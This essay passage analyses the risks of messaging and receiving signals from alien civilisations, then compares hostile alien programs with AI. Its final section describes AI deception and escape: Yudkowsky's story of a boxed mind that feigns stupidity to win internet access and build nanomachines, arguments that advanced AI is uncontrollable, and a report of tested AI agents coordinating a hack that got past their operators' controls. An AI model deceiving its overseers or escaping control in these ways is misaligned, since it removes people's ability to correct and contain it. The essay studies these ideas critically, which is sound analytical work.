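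Haqq-Misra and colleagues multiply the volume of space that a transmitter covers by the share of the time it is on. On that measure, aliens are much more likely to have noticed Earth's leakage than any METI transmission so far. But the measure treats all stars alike, so it understates the effect of a beam aimed at a promising planet. Arecibo transmitted only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, so a serious project with a similar transmitter that never stopped would cover 50 to 100 times as much space.

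Brin and Gertz see a contradiction in defending METI by saying that Earth is already detectable. If aliens have found us, they ask, what is the point of transmitting? On Vakoch's theory there is a point, because aliens may know about us and still be waiting for an invitation. But METI would then be meant to change how those aliens behave, so its supporters can't also say that it makes no difference. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) lists other reasons why METI might have no effect, such as that there are no aliens or that they don't care enough to look, but these would make it useless as well as safe.

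### Weighing the benefits and harms

Haqq-Misra and colleagues write the value of a METI project as

*U* = *p* × *M* × Λ + *B* − *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that aliens detect the signal, and *M* is the average effect of their response on humanity, which may be positive or negative. *B* is the benefit that doesn't depend on a reply, such as education and public interest, and *C* is the cost. The factor Λ is 1 if civilisations typically last long enough for a signal to cross the distance between them, and 0 if they don't.

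If the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, the nearest is about 2,500 light years away, and with lifetimes of 10,000 years Λ is 1. If there are only ten, the nearest is about 15,000 light years away and Λ is 0, so the project can do no harm or good through contact and the message becomes a time capsule. But this step assumes typical lifetimes, and a dangerous civilisation might have lasted far longer than most.

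Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to estimate *p* or *M* because nobody has the data, so the equation can't show whether METI is worthwhile overall. We can still use it to compare transmissions. Weak, brief messages barely add to the detectability that Earth's radio leakage already creates, so they have almost no effect on *p* and still bring the benefits in *B*. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that such projects should continue. They also assume that the benefits of everyday radio outweigh any danger it creates. This is hard to prove, but people won't give up radio and radar to avoid being detected.

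For a strong, long-lasting beam, the answer depends entirely on whether *M* is positive, and they reach no verdict on that. They say people's answers will depend heavily on existing beliefs about aliens. In The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2023), Haqq-Misra went further and argued that it is fundamentally impossible to know the outcome of contact in advance.

Lone Signal paid for the research and asked for its own transmitter to be included, though Haqq-Misra and colleagues state that they worked independently. The finding that the company's project was safe is believable because it follows from the weakness of the signal, which also casts doubt on the company's pitch of reaching the stars.

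### When neither side can explain itself

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) use game theory to try to guess the sign of *M* without data. They start from the difficulty of conveying meaning without a shared setting, a problem that signals alone cannot solve, according to an influential view in the philosophy of language. They argue that if neither side can learn what the other intends, the result could be a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks only because it fears an attack.

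The following payoffs are invented to show how the trap works. They are the payoffs to one civilisation, and the other faces the same choices:

| | The other waits | The other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **We wait** | 10 | 0 |
| **We attack** | 8 | 3 |

If both wait, each gets the best possible result, and neither gains by switching to attack. But if one expects an attack, it does better to attack too. Let *q* be the chance that the other side waits. Waiting is then worth 10*q* on average, and attacking is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 5*q*. Waiting is better only if *q* is above 60 per cent. A civilisation that thinks the other side is equally likely to wait or attack will therefore attack, although both would prefer peace.

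Even a perfect translation might not help much. With these payoffs, a civilisation that plans to attack gets 8 instead of 3 if its victim waits, so it would promise peace just as a peaceful civilisation would. The receiver would therefore need evidence that the promise will be kept before trusting it.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that knowledge of where a civilisation lives is an information hazard. An astronomer who detected an alien civilisation and published its location would create the same hazard, by giving the location to everyone on Earth who might want to contact or threaten its inhabitants.

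*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) tested the idea in a computer simulation. The simulated civilisations grow in technological power at different speeds, get noisy information about one another, and can attack, hide or do nothing. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that cared about others sometimes struck first when they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want later.

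The simulation leaves out the main objections, which Kuusela and Roy raise themselves. It assumes that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. Real distances would make a first strike risky. If the target is 100 light years away and the weapon travels at a tenth of light speed, the attacker sees the target as it was 100 years ago, and the weapon takes another 1,000 years to arrive. The target therefore has 1,100 years to develop beyond what the attacker saw. By then it may be stronger than the attacker, or have survivors on other worlds who want revenge. Other civilisations might also notice the attack and turn on the attacker.

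In the game above, suppose that half of all attacks on a waiting civilisation fail, and that a failed attack is worth nothing. The average payoff from attacking a civilisation that waits then falls from 8 to 4. If nothing else changes, waiting is better whenever *q* is above 33 per cent, which includes even odds. But delay can also encourage an attack, because a civilisation that fears a growing rival has a reason to strike before the rival grows further.

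A transmission from Earth also fits the game badly. Gertz imagines aliens who receive our message, panic because we know about them, and decide to destroy us first. But we would be transmitting without knowing whether anyone is there, and we have no weapon that could cross interstellar space. Aliens who kept quiet would probably remain hidden, whereas an attack might give them away. The game is a much better fit for two armed civilisations that have already found each other.

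Others doubt that the trap would lead to an attack even then. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. Since none of them has attacked us, something may be restraining them, perhaps the fear of being seen to attack. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* describes a 2023 paper by Steven Firth, who thinks the trap depends on players who put avoiding risk above all else. He expects advanced civilisations to seek the large rewards of cooperation, because developing technology requires people to cooperate. Gertz's example of dolphins shows the flaw in this reasoning, because dolphins cooperate well with one another and can be friendly to humans but still kill squid.

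### An estimate from human invasions

To estimate the danger of sending a message, Caballero counted 51 countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022. For each, he took its share of all invasions, weighted it by the country's share of world military spending, and averaged the results over all 195 countries. This gave 0.026 per cent, which he raised to 0.028 per cent to allow for uncertainty.

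He then projected this figure forward to the time when humans might be able to invade a planet around another star. Each year, invasions have become about 1.15 per cent less frequent, while energy use has risen by 2.24 per cent. At those rates, humanity would reach the energy use he associates with interstellar travel in about 260 years, by which time his figure would have fallen to 0.0014 per cent. He applied that percentage to an upper estimate of 15,785 civilisations in the galaxy and got 0.22 malicious ones.

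Finally, he divided these among 40 billion habitable planets and concluded that the chance of sending a message to a malicious civilisation is 0.0000000552 per cent, or about one in 1.8 billion. But 0.22 divided by 40 billion is about one in 180 billion, so he seems to have dropped a percentage sign and overstated his result a hundredfold. The printed figure is also only 18 times smaller than his chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact, one in 100 million a year, though he claims it is a hundred times smaller. He is comparing the risk from one message with the risk over one year, which is of little use unless we know how many messages people send each year.

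The method has deeper problems than the arithmetic. The 0.026 per cent is an average of weighted shares, not the probability of an event, and it would roughly double if the same invasions had taken place in a world with half as many countries. About two thirds of it comes from the United States, because of its large military budget. Countries also invade neighbours they can reach within days, often over territory or security, and we can infer little from any of this about creatures that evolved elsewhere. Caballero extends a trend of about fifty years over more than 250 years, while a civilisation that receives our message may be millions of years old.

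The result is so small mainly because Caballero assumes that hardly any planets have a civilisation. By his figures, the chance for a randomly chosen habitable planet is about one in 2.5 million. He suggests that people could send 18,000 messages before the risk matched that of an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Together, those messages would have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching anybody. Senders would choose their targets more carefully, but choosing planets more likely to reply would also raise the risk. He also leaves out any civilisation that overhears the signal farther along the beam.

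### What might our messages do to others?

If a message from space could harm us, ours could harm whoever receives it. Hippke and Learned therefore advise against sending code. They recommend sending a plain-text encyclopedia, pictures and music in simple formats that the receivers could read without an advanced computer. Receivers would never have to choose between running a stranger's program and throwing the message away.

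The advice rules out messages like CosmicOS and any compression that needs a program to undo it. A slower message seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the receivers can't check the sender's good faith.

A message can be dangerous even if it contains no code. An encyclopedia could include a fast method of breaking encryption or the design of a weapon, and rival states among the receivers might race to use it. Sending the internet would be worse, because it contains a lot of code, including malware. Mathematics, astronomy and music would probably be safest for both sender and receivers.

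The receivers of even a harmless greeting would have to decide whether to answer it. They might also argue about whether it was a trap, and they would have no way of asking us. If they did answer, they would reveal themselves to Earth, where, as Gertz complains, nobody had arranged to listen.

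## What rules apply, and what further restrictions have been proposed?

Anyone who receives an alien message is allowed to run the programs in it, and to answer it if they have a strong enough transmitter. In 2022, Wright and colleagues found no significant restrictions on SETI or METI apart from a general lack of government money. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation based in Paris, has voluntary principles for researchers. Its SETI committee drafted them in the 1980s and has revised them twice.

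### The declarations before 2026

The first version was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Under it, discoverers check that an alien intelligence is the most plausible explanation for the evidence, then tell the other parties to the declaration, who try to confirm the finding. Nobody announces anything publicly until the evidence looks credible. The discoverers then inform astronomers worldwide, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and several scientific bodies, and release the news "promptly, openly, and widely".

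They also store the data permanently, let other scientists analyse the recordings, and seek international agreement to keep the signal's frequency clear. Nobody should respond before "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. The drafters left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed an agreement under which a United Nations committee on outer space would discuss whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any interested country could take part. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public could read it beforehand.

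This draft's wording covers any communication with extraterrestrials, so it would have applied to METI too, although people usually describe it as a set of rules for replies. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the UN committee received both documents in 2000, and they still call the second one a draft.

In 2010 the SETI committee adopted a shorter version of the 1989 declaration. Under its rule on replies, signatories will not respond "without first seeking guidance and consent" from a body such as the United Nations (quoted in Gertz 2016, *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*). Read literally, this requires them to ask for consent but not to get it.

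| Version | Whom it addresses | Rule on sending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Researchers and institutions that join | No response before international consultations |
| 1995 (draft) | Countries | No communication of any kind before international consultations |
| 2010 | Signatories | No response without first seeking guidance and consent |
| 2026 | Everyone in scientific SETI, with no signatories | No reply until international consultations reach an outcome |

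### What the 2026 version requires

The current text, which the International Academy of Astronautics dated 1 June, is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Discoverers should try to confirm a signal with several observatories, different instruments and more than one organisation. They don't have to disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery, though they may need to say something earlier to dispel rumours.

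Rumours of a detection are likely. Michael Garrett, who now chairs the SETI committee, gives two examples in Space.com's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*. News of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before its discoverers published it. BLC-1, a candidate SETI signal that turned out to be human interference, appeared in *The Guardian* before *Nature*.

After confirmation, the discoverers should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should also produce a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data and "any detected information content". An astronomer who follows the rules will therefore publish the message itself. At least two archives in different places should keep all the data in a form that other scientists can use.

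Under the principle, nobody should reply until consultations through the United Nations and other representative bodies reach an outcome. The drafters left the procedure to a separate agreement, as the first declaration had 37 years earlier. If the consultations never reach an outcome, people who follow the principle can never reply. Garrett told Space.com he was sure his committee would advise against replying anyway.

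The reply rule was difficult to settle. According to Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026), in *A new version of the SETI protocols*, the October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, and the August 2025 draft offered milder alternatives for discussion. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in its press release that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, but only 30 replied. The committee's members then approved the final text in a vote that ended in January 2026, and Garrett and colleagues report a very high approval rate among those who voted.

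Nobody signs the new declaration, because its drafters decided that the whole SETI community should be responsible for it. The SETI League had pointed out that the 1989 rules bound only their signatories. The new approach removes that problem, but no person or institution has made a specific promise, and the declaration has no legal force. Garrett thinks the discoverer will probably be someone outside SETI who notices an anomaly in other astronomical data and may never have heard of these rules.

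### Does any of it cover harmful messages?

The 2026 declaration contains no rule about harmful content. Garrett acknowledged to Cooper that the new protocols don't expressly address the risk, but said their instructions on data would reduce it indirectly. He was referring to a passage recommending "best practices for the safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data".

In context, "safe" most naturally means safe from loss or damage, because the surrounding sentences deal with monitoring the signal, storing recordings in more than one place and giving other scientists access. The next principle mentions "precautionary protocols" alongside tamper-proof records as a way to protect the evidence. The provisions on researchers' safety respond to harassment and intense media attention.

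Ordinary security would still help a little, since a tamper-proof archive would stop a hoaxer from adding malicious code to a genuine recording. But the declaration also encourages open access and standard formats, which would make it easier for anyone to obtain and run an alien program. If discoverers follow the declaration, more people will probably have a copy.

The Academy plans to add best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct, and to review them periodically. A rule about received programs could go in these documents without revising the declaration again, a process that took four years this time.

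The SETI committee also plans a permanent post-detection sub-committee. After a confirmed discovery, it would help scientists and the public interpret the evidence, discuss the wider implications, and help get accurate information to news organisations and social media companies. It could also advise governments and the United Nations if asked, but it would have no power to stop anyone from running a program contained in a message. The declaration calls for international members from science, ethics, law, the social sciences and communications, but doesn't mention computer security or artificial intelligence, the two fields most relevant to such a program.

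### Turchin's additions

Turchin argued in 2018 that the existing protocol gave little protection because it encouraged people to share a message widely. He suggested several additions, and the 2026 version includes none of them.

The simplest proposed restriction is that nobody should follow instructions in a message, run a program from it or build a machine it describes. This rule requires no secrecy and imposes no burden before a detection. Taken literally, though, it would forbid running even a short program for unpacking photographs. A more practical rule would let receivers write their own software for any method they fully understood. Enforcement would depend on how much computing power a program needed, because governments could supervise a few large computing centres but couldn't check every laptop.

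Turchin also proposes keeping the signal's exact source secret from everyone except its discoverers and a small group of trustees. The discoverers and trustees would not publish the full content, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer connected to the internet. Keeping the source secret conflicts with verification, because other observatories can't confirm a signal without knowing where to look. Turchin notes that once people know the position and frequency of a strong signal, a private dish one to three metres across might be enough to record it.

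Gertz proposes announcing the discovery but giving the data to a standing committee that reports to the UN Security Council. Linguists could study the message without learning where it came from, and a few approved astronomers would receive the coordinates. Anyone who released the data without permission could face criminal charges.

Gertz compares this to smallpox, which scientists keep in a few authorised laboratories because they understand the danger. The comparison works badly for a repeating signal, which reaches every dish on the side of the Earth facing its source. Gertz concedes that hiding the coordinates would be difficult, at least in Western democracies. His system would work best for a signal that arrived only once, because the discoverers might have the only recording, but such a signal would also be the hardest to confirm.

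Matthew Barnett, who estimated the risk from SETI in 2022, favours the more modest step of reviewing a message before publishing it. Reviewers could look for a description of a computer or anything resembling code, without running anything. They couldn't certify that a complex message was safe, and other people might record the signal during the review if it repeated. But a delay of a few weeks would give governments and scientists time to warn the public and discuss a ban on running programs from the message.

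### Jamming the signal or stopping the search

If a message proved dangerous, Turchin proposes banning people from downloading it again or owning equipment that could do so, and jamming it from a special satellite. The equipment ban would be very broad if a dish a few metres wide could receive the message, because people use dishes of that size for satellite television.

Drowning out the signal would probably take little power, since anything from another star is extremely faint when it arrives. Covering the whole planet would be harder, because a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, covers less than half of the Earth's surface. Jamming would take at least three such satellites, and they would still miss the poles. Astronomers can also combine several dishes to cancel interference from a known direction. Laser flashes would be harder still to hide, because an optical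 telescope views only a small patch of sky at a time, and the satellite would have to be in that patch.

Jamming would not affect recordings people had already made. Discoverers who followed the 2026 declaration would also seek international agreement to protect the same frequency from interference.

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, or at least understands AI better. Failing that, he would concentrate all the research in one centre. He admits that a postponement is unlikely because many independent groups are enthusiastic about the search. The astronomer Alexander Panov told him that postponement wouldn't work and that a united international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

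If SETI were postponed, astronomers doing other work might still find a signal. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is already surveying the sky, and the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, will soon add more data. Postponing SETI would reduce the danger somewhat, since an ordinary survey might detect a bright beacon without recording the faint message beside it. But the discoverer would have no training in SETI, and few specialists would be ready to help.

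A single research centre would limit the number of copies, but only if nobody outside could receive the signal. It would also make independent confirmation difficult and give the host country an advantage.

### The unilateralist's curse

Limiting the number of copies matters because small risks add up across groups. If each group independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of running a program, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with 1,000.

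The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Some of them will overestimate the benefits. If they all act on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the group takes harmful actions more often than a single careful person would, even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

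Suppose five laboratories study a program that is in fact harmful, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The result depends on how they decide:

| How they decide | Chance that someone runs the harmful program |
| --- | --- |
| Only one laboratory has the program | 16% |
| All five have it, and each acts on its own judgement | 58% |
| All five have it and follow a majority vote | 3% |
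| All five have it and run it only if they all agree | 0.01% |

Sharing the program with more laboratories greatly improves the decision if they act together, but is dangerous if each acts separately. Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to defer to the group. A scientist who alone thinks a program is safe should treat the others' doubts as evidence that she is wrong.

The low figures for joint decisions depend on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. A program designed to look safe would probably mislead all of them in the same way, and a vote would then offer much less protection. Requiring unanimity can also block a beneficial program. If each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five will approve it only 42 per cent of the time.

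Secrecy has the same problem, since one insider who believes the public has a right to know can release everything. If 50 people know the secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of a leak is about 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent within five years.

### Could secrecy start a conflict?

Wisian and Traphagan based their 2020 warning about a struggle between states on realpolitik, the theory that states pursue their own power and that law does little to restrain them. In Centauri Dreams, Wisian supposes that only about a dozen facilities in the world could exchange messages with another star, and notes that the United States and its allies had far more targets in Iraq. A superpower might therefore believe that it could keep its own access and destroy everyone else's, which could lead to "the first information-driven world war".

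According to Wright and colleagues, the original paper recommends guarding radio telescopes somewhat as countries guard nuclear power plants and biological weapons laboratories, and protecting the scientists and their families. In his own summary, Wisian instead proposes binding treaties and observatories that are international by design. Each partner country would have people in the chain of command and receive the data through a channel that the others couldn't interrupt.

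Wright and colleagues argue that a contest over a monopoly would make sense only in very narrow circumstances. The signal would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information but too weak for any except the largest telescopes to detect. It would also have to contain physics advanced enough to let one country dominate the world, yet simple enough for that country to use quickly. Even then, other countries' nuclear weapons would deter an attack.

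They also point out that a conversation would be slow. Even the nearest star is about four light years away, so an answer to any question would take at least eight years. Most stars that SETI researchers search are at least 200 light years away, and an answer from there would take 400 years or more. Rivals would have plenty of time to build their own receivers. This is a strong reply to the fear that one country could monopolize a conversation, but a weaker one if the message contains a complete program, because the first country to decode it could use the program without asking the sender anything.

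Wright and colleagues think heavy security would be dangerous, because a mistaken belief in a monopoly could be enough to start a conflict. If an observatory suddenly acquired armed guards and stopped sharing data, other countries might conclude that it had found something, even if it hadn't. They would then have a reason to spy on it or attack it. Guards would also offer little protection, because thousands of commercial dishes could receive a signal. However, Wright and colleagues support protecting individual scientists from harassment and violence.

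They recommend openness instead. SETI researchers would publish their raw data as soon as possible, so that other astronomers would notice if one group suddenly stopped. Countries would exchange scientists, and researchers would explain to officials why nobody could keep a signal to themselves. Governments could also make data sharing a legal obligation. Such transparency has precedents. Under the Antarctic Treaty, for example, member countries can send observers to inspect any station on the continent at any time.

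Openness also gives independent astronomers the data they need to check a claim, and the public has more reason to believe a discovery that scientists in rival countries have confirmed. *#FoundThem* (2016) goes furthest, recommending that scientists publish a candidate signal, with all its data, when they submit it for peer review. This carries almost no risk for a plain tone, but it could give everyone an information-rich message before anybody had considered whether it was dangerous.

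Wright and colleagues worry about rivalry between states, while Turchin worries about hostile content. Openness reduces the danger of rivalry but increases the danger from hostile content, because it gives more people access to the program. Secrecy has the opposite effects while it lasts, but a repeating signal or a leak would probably end it quickly. Many groups would then have the program, and governments would have less reason to trust one another.

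Countries could also share a message and still agree not to run its programs. They could discuss the same evidence and decide together, which is the best protection against the unilateralist's curse. If each kept its copy secret, none could know who else had the programs or what they planned to do with them. An agreement not to run the programs would still be hard to enforce if one person with an ordinary computer could break it.

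### Restricting transmissions

A footnote to the 2026 declaration excludes METI before a confirmed detection. In 2015, scientists and other public figures called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Gertz lists Elon Musk, the SETI scientist Dan Werthimer and the physicist Paul Davies among the signatories. Michael Michaud, the former American diplomat who drafted the first protocol, also signed.

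Gertz complains that METI's supporters agree to consult others before answering a signal but feel free to transmit before they have found one. He sees no logic in this, and he is partly right, because either kind of message can reveal the Earth to a dangerous civilisation. But there is some reason to treat a reply differently. It goes to someone who certainly existed when their signal left, so it is far more likely than a blind transmission to have consequences.

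Gertz wants to make it a crime to intentionally send another star a signal stronger than a television broadcast. He would also stop powerful radars from transmitting when their target passes in front of a nearby star or crosses the plane of the Milky Way. He would leave listening unregulated until someone detects a signal.

Gertz argues that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits METI without international consultation, because it covers experiments that might cause harm. This is doubtful, since the article mainly concerns activities in space that could interfere with those of other countries, and Gertz admits that the treaty doesn't explicitly cover transmissions from the ground. He also suggests that sending the internet to aliens would break American rules on exporting military technology. Those rules exempt information that is already public. Gertz answers that the information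 isn't public among aliens, but a court would have to read the rules in a very unusual way to accept this.

A new law against strong transmissions might work better. Only a handful of countries have powerful enough transmitters, and national agencies could refuse to let METI groups use them. Gertz doubts that anyone would go to prison, because a transmitter's director and staff would be unlikely to take part in a crime. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on every transmission into space, but the weak ones that escaped a narrower ban would add little to the Earth's visibility.

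It is harder to say who should give permission. Gertz would require the approval of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. This would prevent one enthusiast from acting for the whole world, but it would also let the most cautious of the five block any transmission. The General Assembly, the preferred body in the 1995 draft, has no veto, but its resolutions generally don't bind countries. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) discusses what a consultation on replies would have to involve for people to accept it as legitimate.

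Gertz also suggests a congress modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists, lawyers and journalists discussed experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The conference produced voluntary guidelines, which he says have largely governed the field since. He expects voluntary rules to work less well for METI, because its most committed supporters would probably ignore them.

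Wright and colleagues quote a 1990 argument that legislation should wait until a detection has happened, since the right response will depend on what people have found. Gertz replies that people would then have to improvise in great haste. Waiting is easier to defend for replies than for METI, because researchers already have a voluntary rule on replies and a delay there does little harm. A law on METI passed only after contact would be too late to prevent the transmission that might have caused that contact.

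## How has the argument been applied to artificial agents?

Writers on dangerous messages have borrowed much from AI research, especially the idea that a capable enough program could talk its keepers into releasing it. Some AI researchers, in turn, list an alien program among the ways people could end up with an AI they can't control, and others use alien messages to explain why a machine built on Earth might be dangerous. James Miller and Turchin worry about an AI from Earth that would send harmful messages to other civilizations.

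### An AI that nobody on Earth built

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the alien program a place in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by whether this happened before or after people put them to use:

| Cause | Before use | After use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On purpose | Someone builds the AI as a weapon | A hacker reverses the AI's goal |
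| By mistake | The designers give it a goal that doesn't match what they want | It misinterprets a command |
| Environment | People extract a complete AI from a SETI signal | A cosmic ray flips a crucial bit |
| Independently | A seed AI drifts away from its rules as it improves itself | A superhuman AI removes the safeguards people added |

Yampolskiy groups the SETI signal with other strange possibilities, such as a program found by searching at random through possible minds, or an animal's mind copied into a computer. In each case, people get a working system that they didn't design. He thinks people are more likely to design or evolve an advanced AI themselves, and he considers an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind.

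An alien program could belong to that kind too. "Environment" describes how the receivers found it, but a hostile sender would have designed it to do harm. Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit more than one category, so the table is best read as a list of possible origins, with no indication of how likely each one is. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes, partly because other researchers had cited it so often.

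Five years later, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy used the SETI literature to help argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He collected supporting results from thirteen fields, reasoning that control is impossible if it requires solving a smaller problem that has no solution. Under astronomy, he quoted Hippke and Learned's conclusion that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty.

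This adds little to his case. Hippke and Learned relied on research about confining AI, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence from astronomy.

Yampolskiy also suggests that superintelligence, if inevitable and uncontrollable, could explain why we see no aliens. But an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread or transmit, and we see no sign of that either. He cites Miller and Felton, who argue that a failed attempt at a friendly AI might have left visible traces, so the lack of traces suggests that such attempts haven't failed often. They add that civilisations may have avoided trying because they found out how dangerous it was.

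*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers an AI on a human probe that meets an alien AI. The alien AI would probably be far older and more capable, so the probe's AI couldn't prove that the alien AI was safe. Unless all advanced AI designs end up alike, the alien AI would also be very unlikely to share human values, because possible designs vary so widely. The argument about proof overlooks the possibility that the alien AI could supply the proof itself, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The probe's AI would then have to make sure that the proof described the program it had met and not a harmless substitute.

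### Is an AI built on Earth just as unknown?

Yampolskiy's strongest use of the comparison concerns Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's proof about whether programs stop. The theorem states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some property of interest, such as being safe.

AI safety researchers reply that they don't need a method that works for every program, because people can design an AI to be safe. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. Russell compares such a machine to a superintelligence from outer space, which he says we would have roughly zero chance of controlling. He thinks the real task is easier because people choose what to build.

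Yampolskiy estimates a 91 per cent chance that the first general AI will be an arbitrary one, built without safety in mind. He reasons that a leading machine learning conference might attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers were each ten times as productive as the others, they would produce only about 9 per cent of the field's output.

The sum is correct, but workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build a general AI or how they will do it. Skipping the workshop also does not make a developer's AI arbitrary. Even a careless company chooses the training data, compares the system with earlier versions and can change it if it misbehaves. The company therefore knows much more about its system than astronomers would know about a program from another star.

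Russell's distinction is less sharp than it looks, though. He himself warns against methods that guarantee we won't understand the result, such as copying a human brain or evolving programs in simulation. Today's neural networks fall in between. Their developers write the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces, and can explain only part of what those numbers do.

### A story in which humans are the program

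Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known comparison between AI and an alien message. It reverses the usual roles by making the humans who receive the message the dangerous party.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change brightness, about one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as bits. The pattern almost repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a grid. It stops after seven weeks and about 4.2 million bits.

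Physicists spend ten years on this frame. Some think it shows objects in five-dimensional space, and others think it is the starting pattern of a cellular automaton. To guard against theories that fit only the data already seen, people show bright students just the first 32 of the 256 rows and test whether the students' theories predict the rest. When a second frame arrives, it fits the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. By the fifth frame, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

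Much later, the humans realise that they live in a simulation and that its operators, who are not very intelligent, are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They pretend to be stupid, persuade the operators to connect them to the internet, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. The episode takes three days for the operators and half a billion years for the humans.

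The humans stand for an AI, and the operators stand for the people who build it. Yudkowsky mainly argues that a mind can learn far more from a little data than people expect, because even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

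Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Suppose a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In the best case, about 1,000 bits of data would make it as likely as all its rivals together. The first frame in the story contains over 4 million bits, although many of them are redundant.

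But this limit assumes that the mind can consider every theory. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could try them all. A real machine would need shortcuts, as human physicists do, and the mathematics doesn't show how good those shortcuts could be. A machine might run out of computing power long before it had used all the information it had.

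Some facts also leave no trace in the data. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. A falling apple might reveal something about gravity, but hardly anything about which operating system the watcher's computer uses. Marcus Leech's case against an accidental infection depended on such facts. In the story, the humans learn the operators' network protocols only after they get access to the network.

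### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An alien program running on an isolated computer would be in much the same position as the humans in the story. An AI built on Earth starts in a very different one:

| | A program from an alien message | An AI built on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it knows about people at first | Whatever its sender could guess | Much of what people have written |
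| What people know about its origin | Only what the message tells them | Its developers know the training method and data |
| Earlier versions | None that people have seen | Many weaker ones |
| What people can do with it | Read, copy and test the code, perhaps without understanding it | The same, and also retrain it by a method they know |
| Access to its maker | None, except by waiting years for a reply | The developers are available throughout |

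Some of these differences make an AI built on Earth safer. Its developers can talk to it as it develops, compare it with weaker systems and correct the problems they find. Weaker systems may also make visible mistakes that warn people before a stronger one is built. In the story, the operators get no warning because nobody like the humans has tried to escape before.

Training an AI on human data probably makes its ideas easier for people to follow than an alien program's would be. But it also removes the protection that the AI's ignorance of humans would provide. An AI that has learned from the internet already knows human languages, common software and what persuades people, so it doesn't have to work these things out from limited evidence.

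The time scale is the least realistic part of the analogy. Half a billion years pass for the humans in three days of their keepers' time, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast. The humans also have a whole planet for experiments, while an AI has only the computers and data that people allow it. Critics of the story add that nobody could work out how a five-dimensional creature reproduces by watching it handle a rock, because too many biologies would fit the same pictures.

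Defenders of the story answer that it is only an aid to intuition. It helps readers imagine being the far more capable party, and it corrects the assumption that a program must stay ignorant if it receives information only through a narrow channel. That defence is fair, but a story that is only an aid to intuition can't also support a forecast. Someone who expects an AI to escape within days has to argue from what actual systems can do.

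*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a scientist at Redwood Research, describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of another company, Hugging Face, over several days. This is good evidence that programs can get past controls their operators relied on, but it bears only indirectly on alien programs. The agents were trained on human software and attacked a familiar kind of computer, whereas a program from another star would have to learn about human software and computers after it started running.

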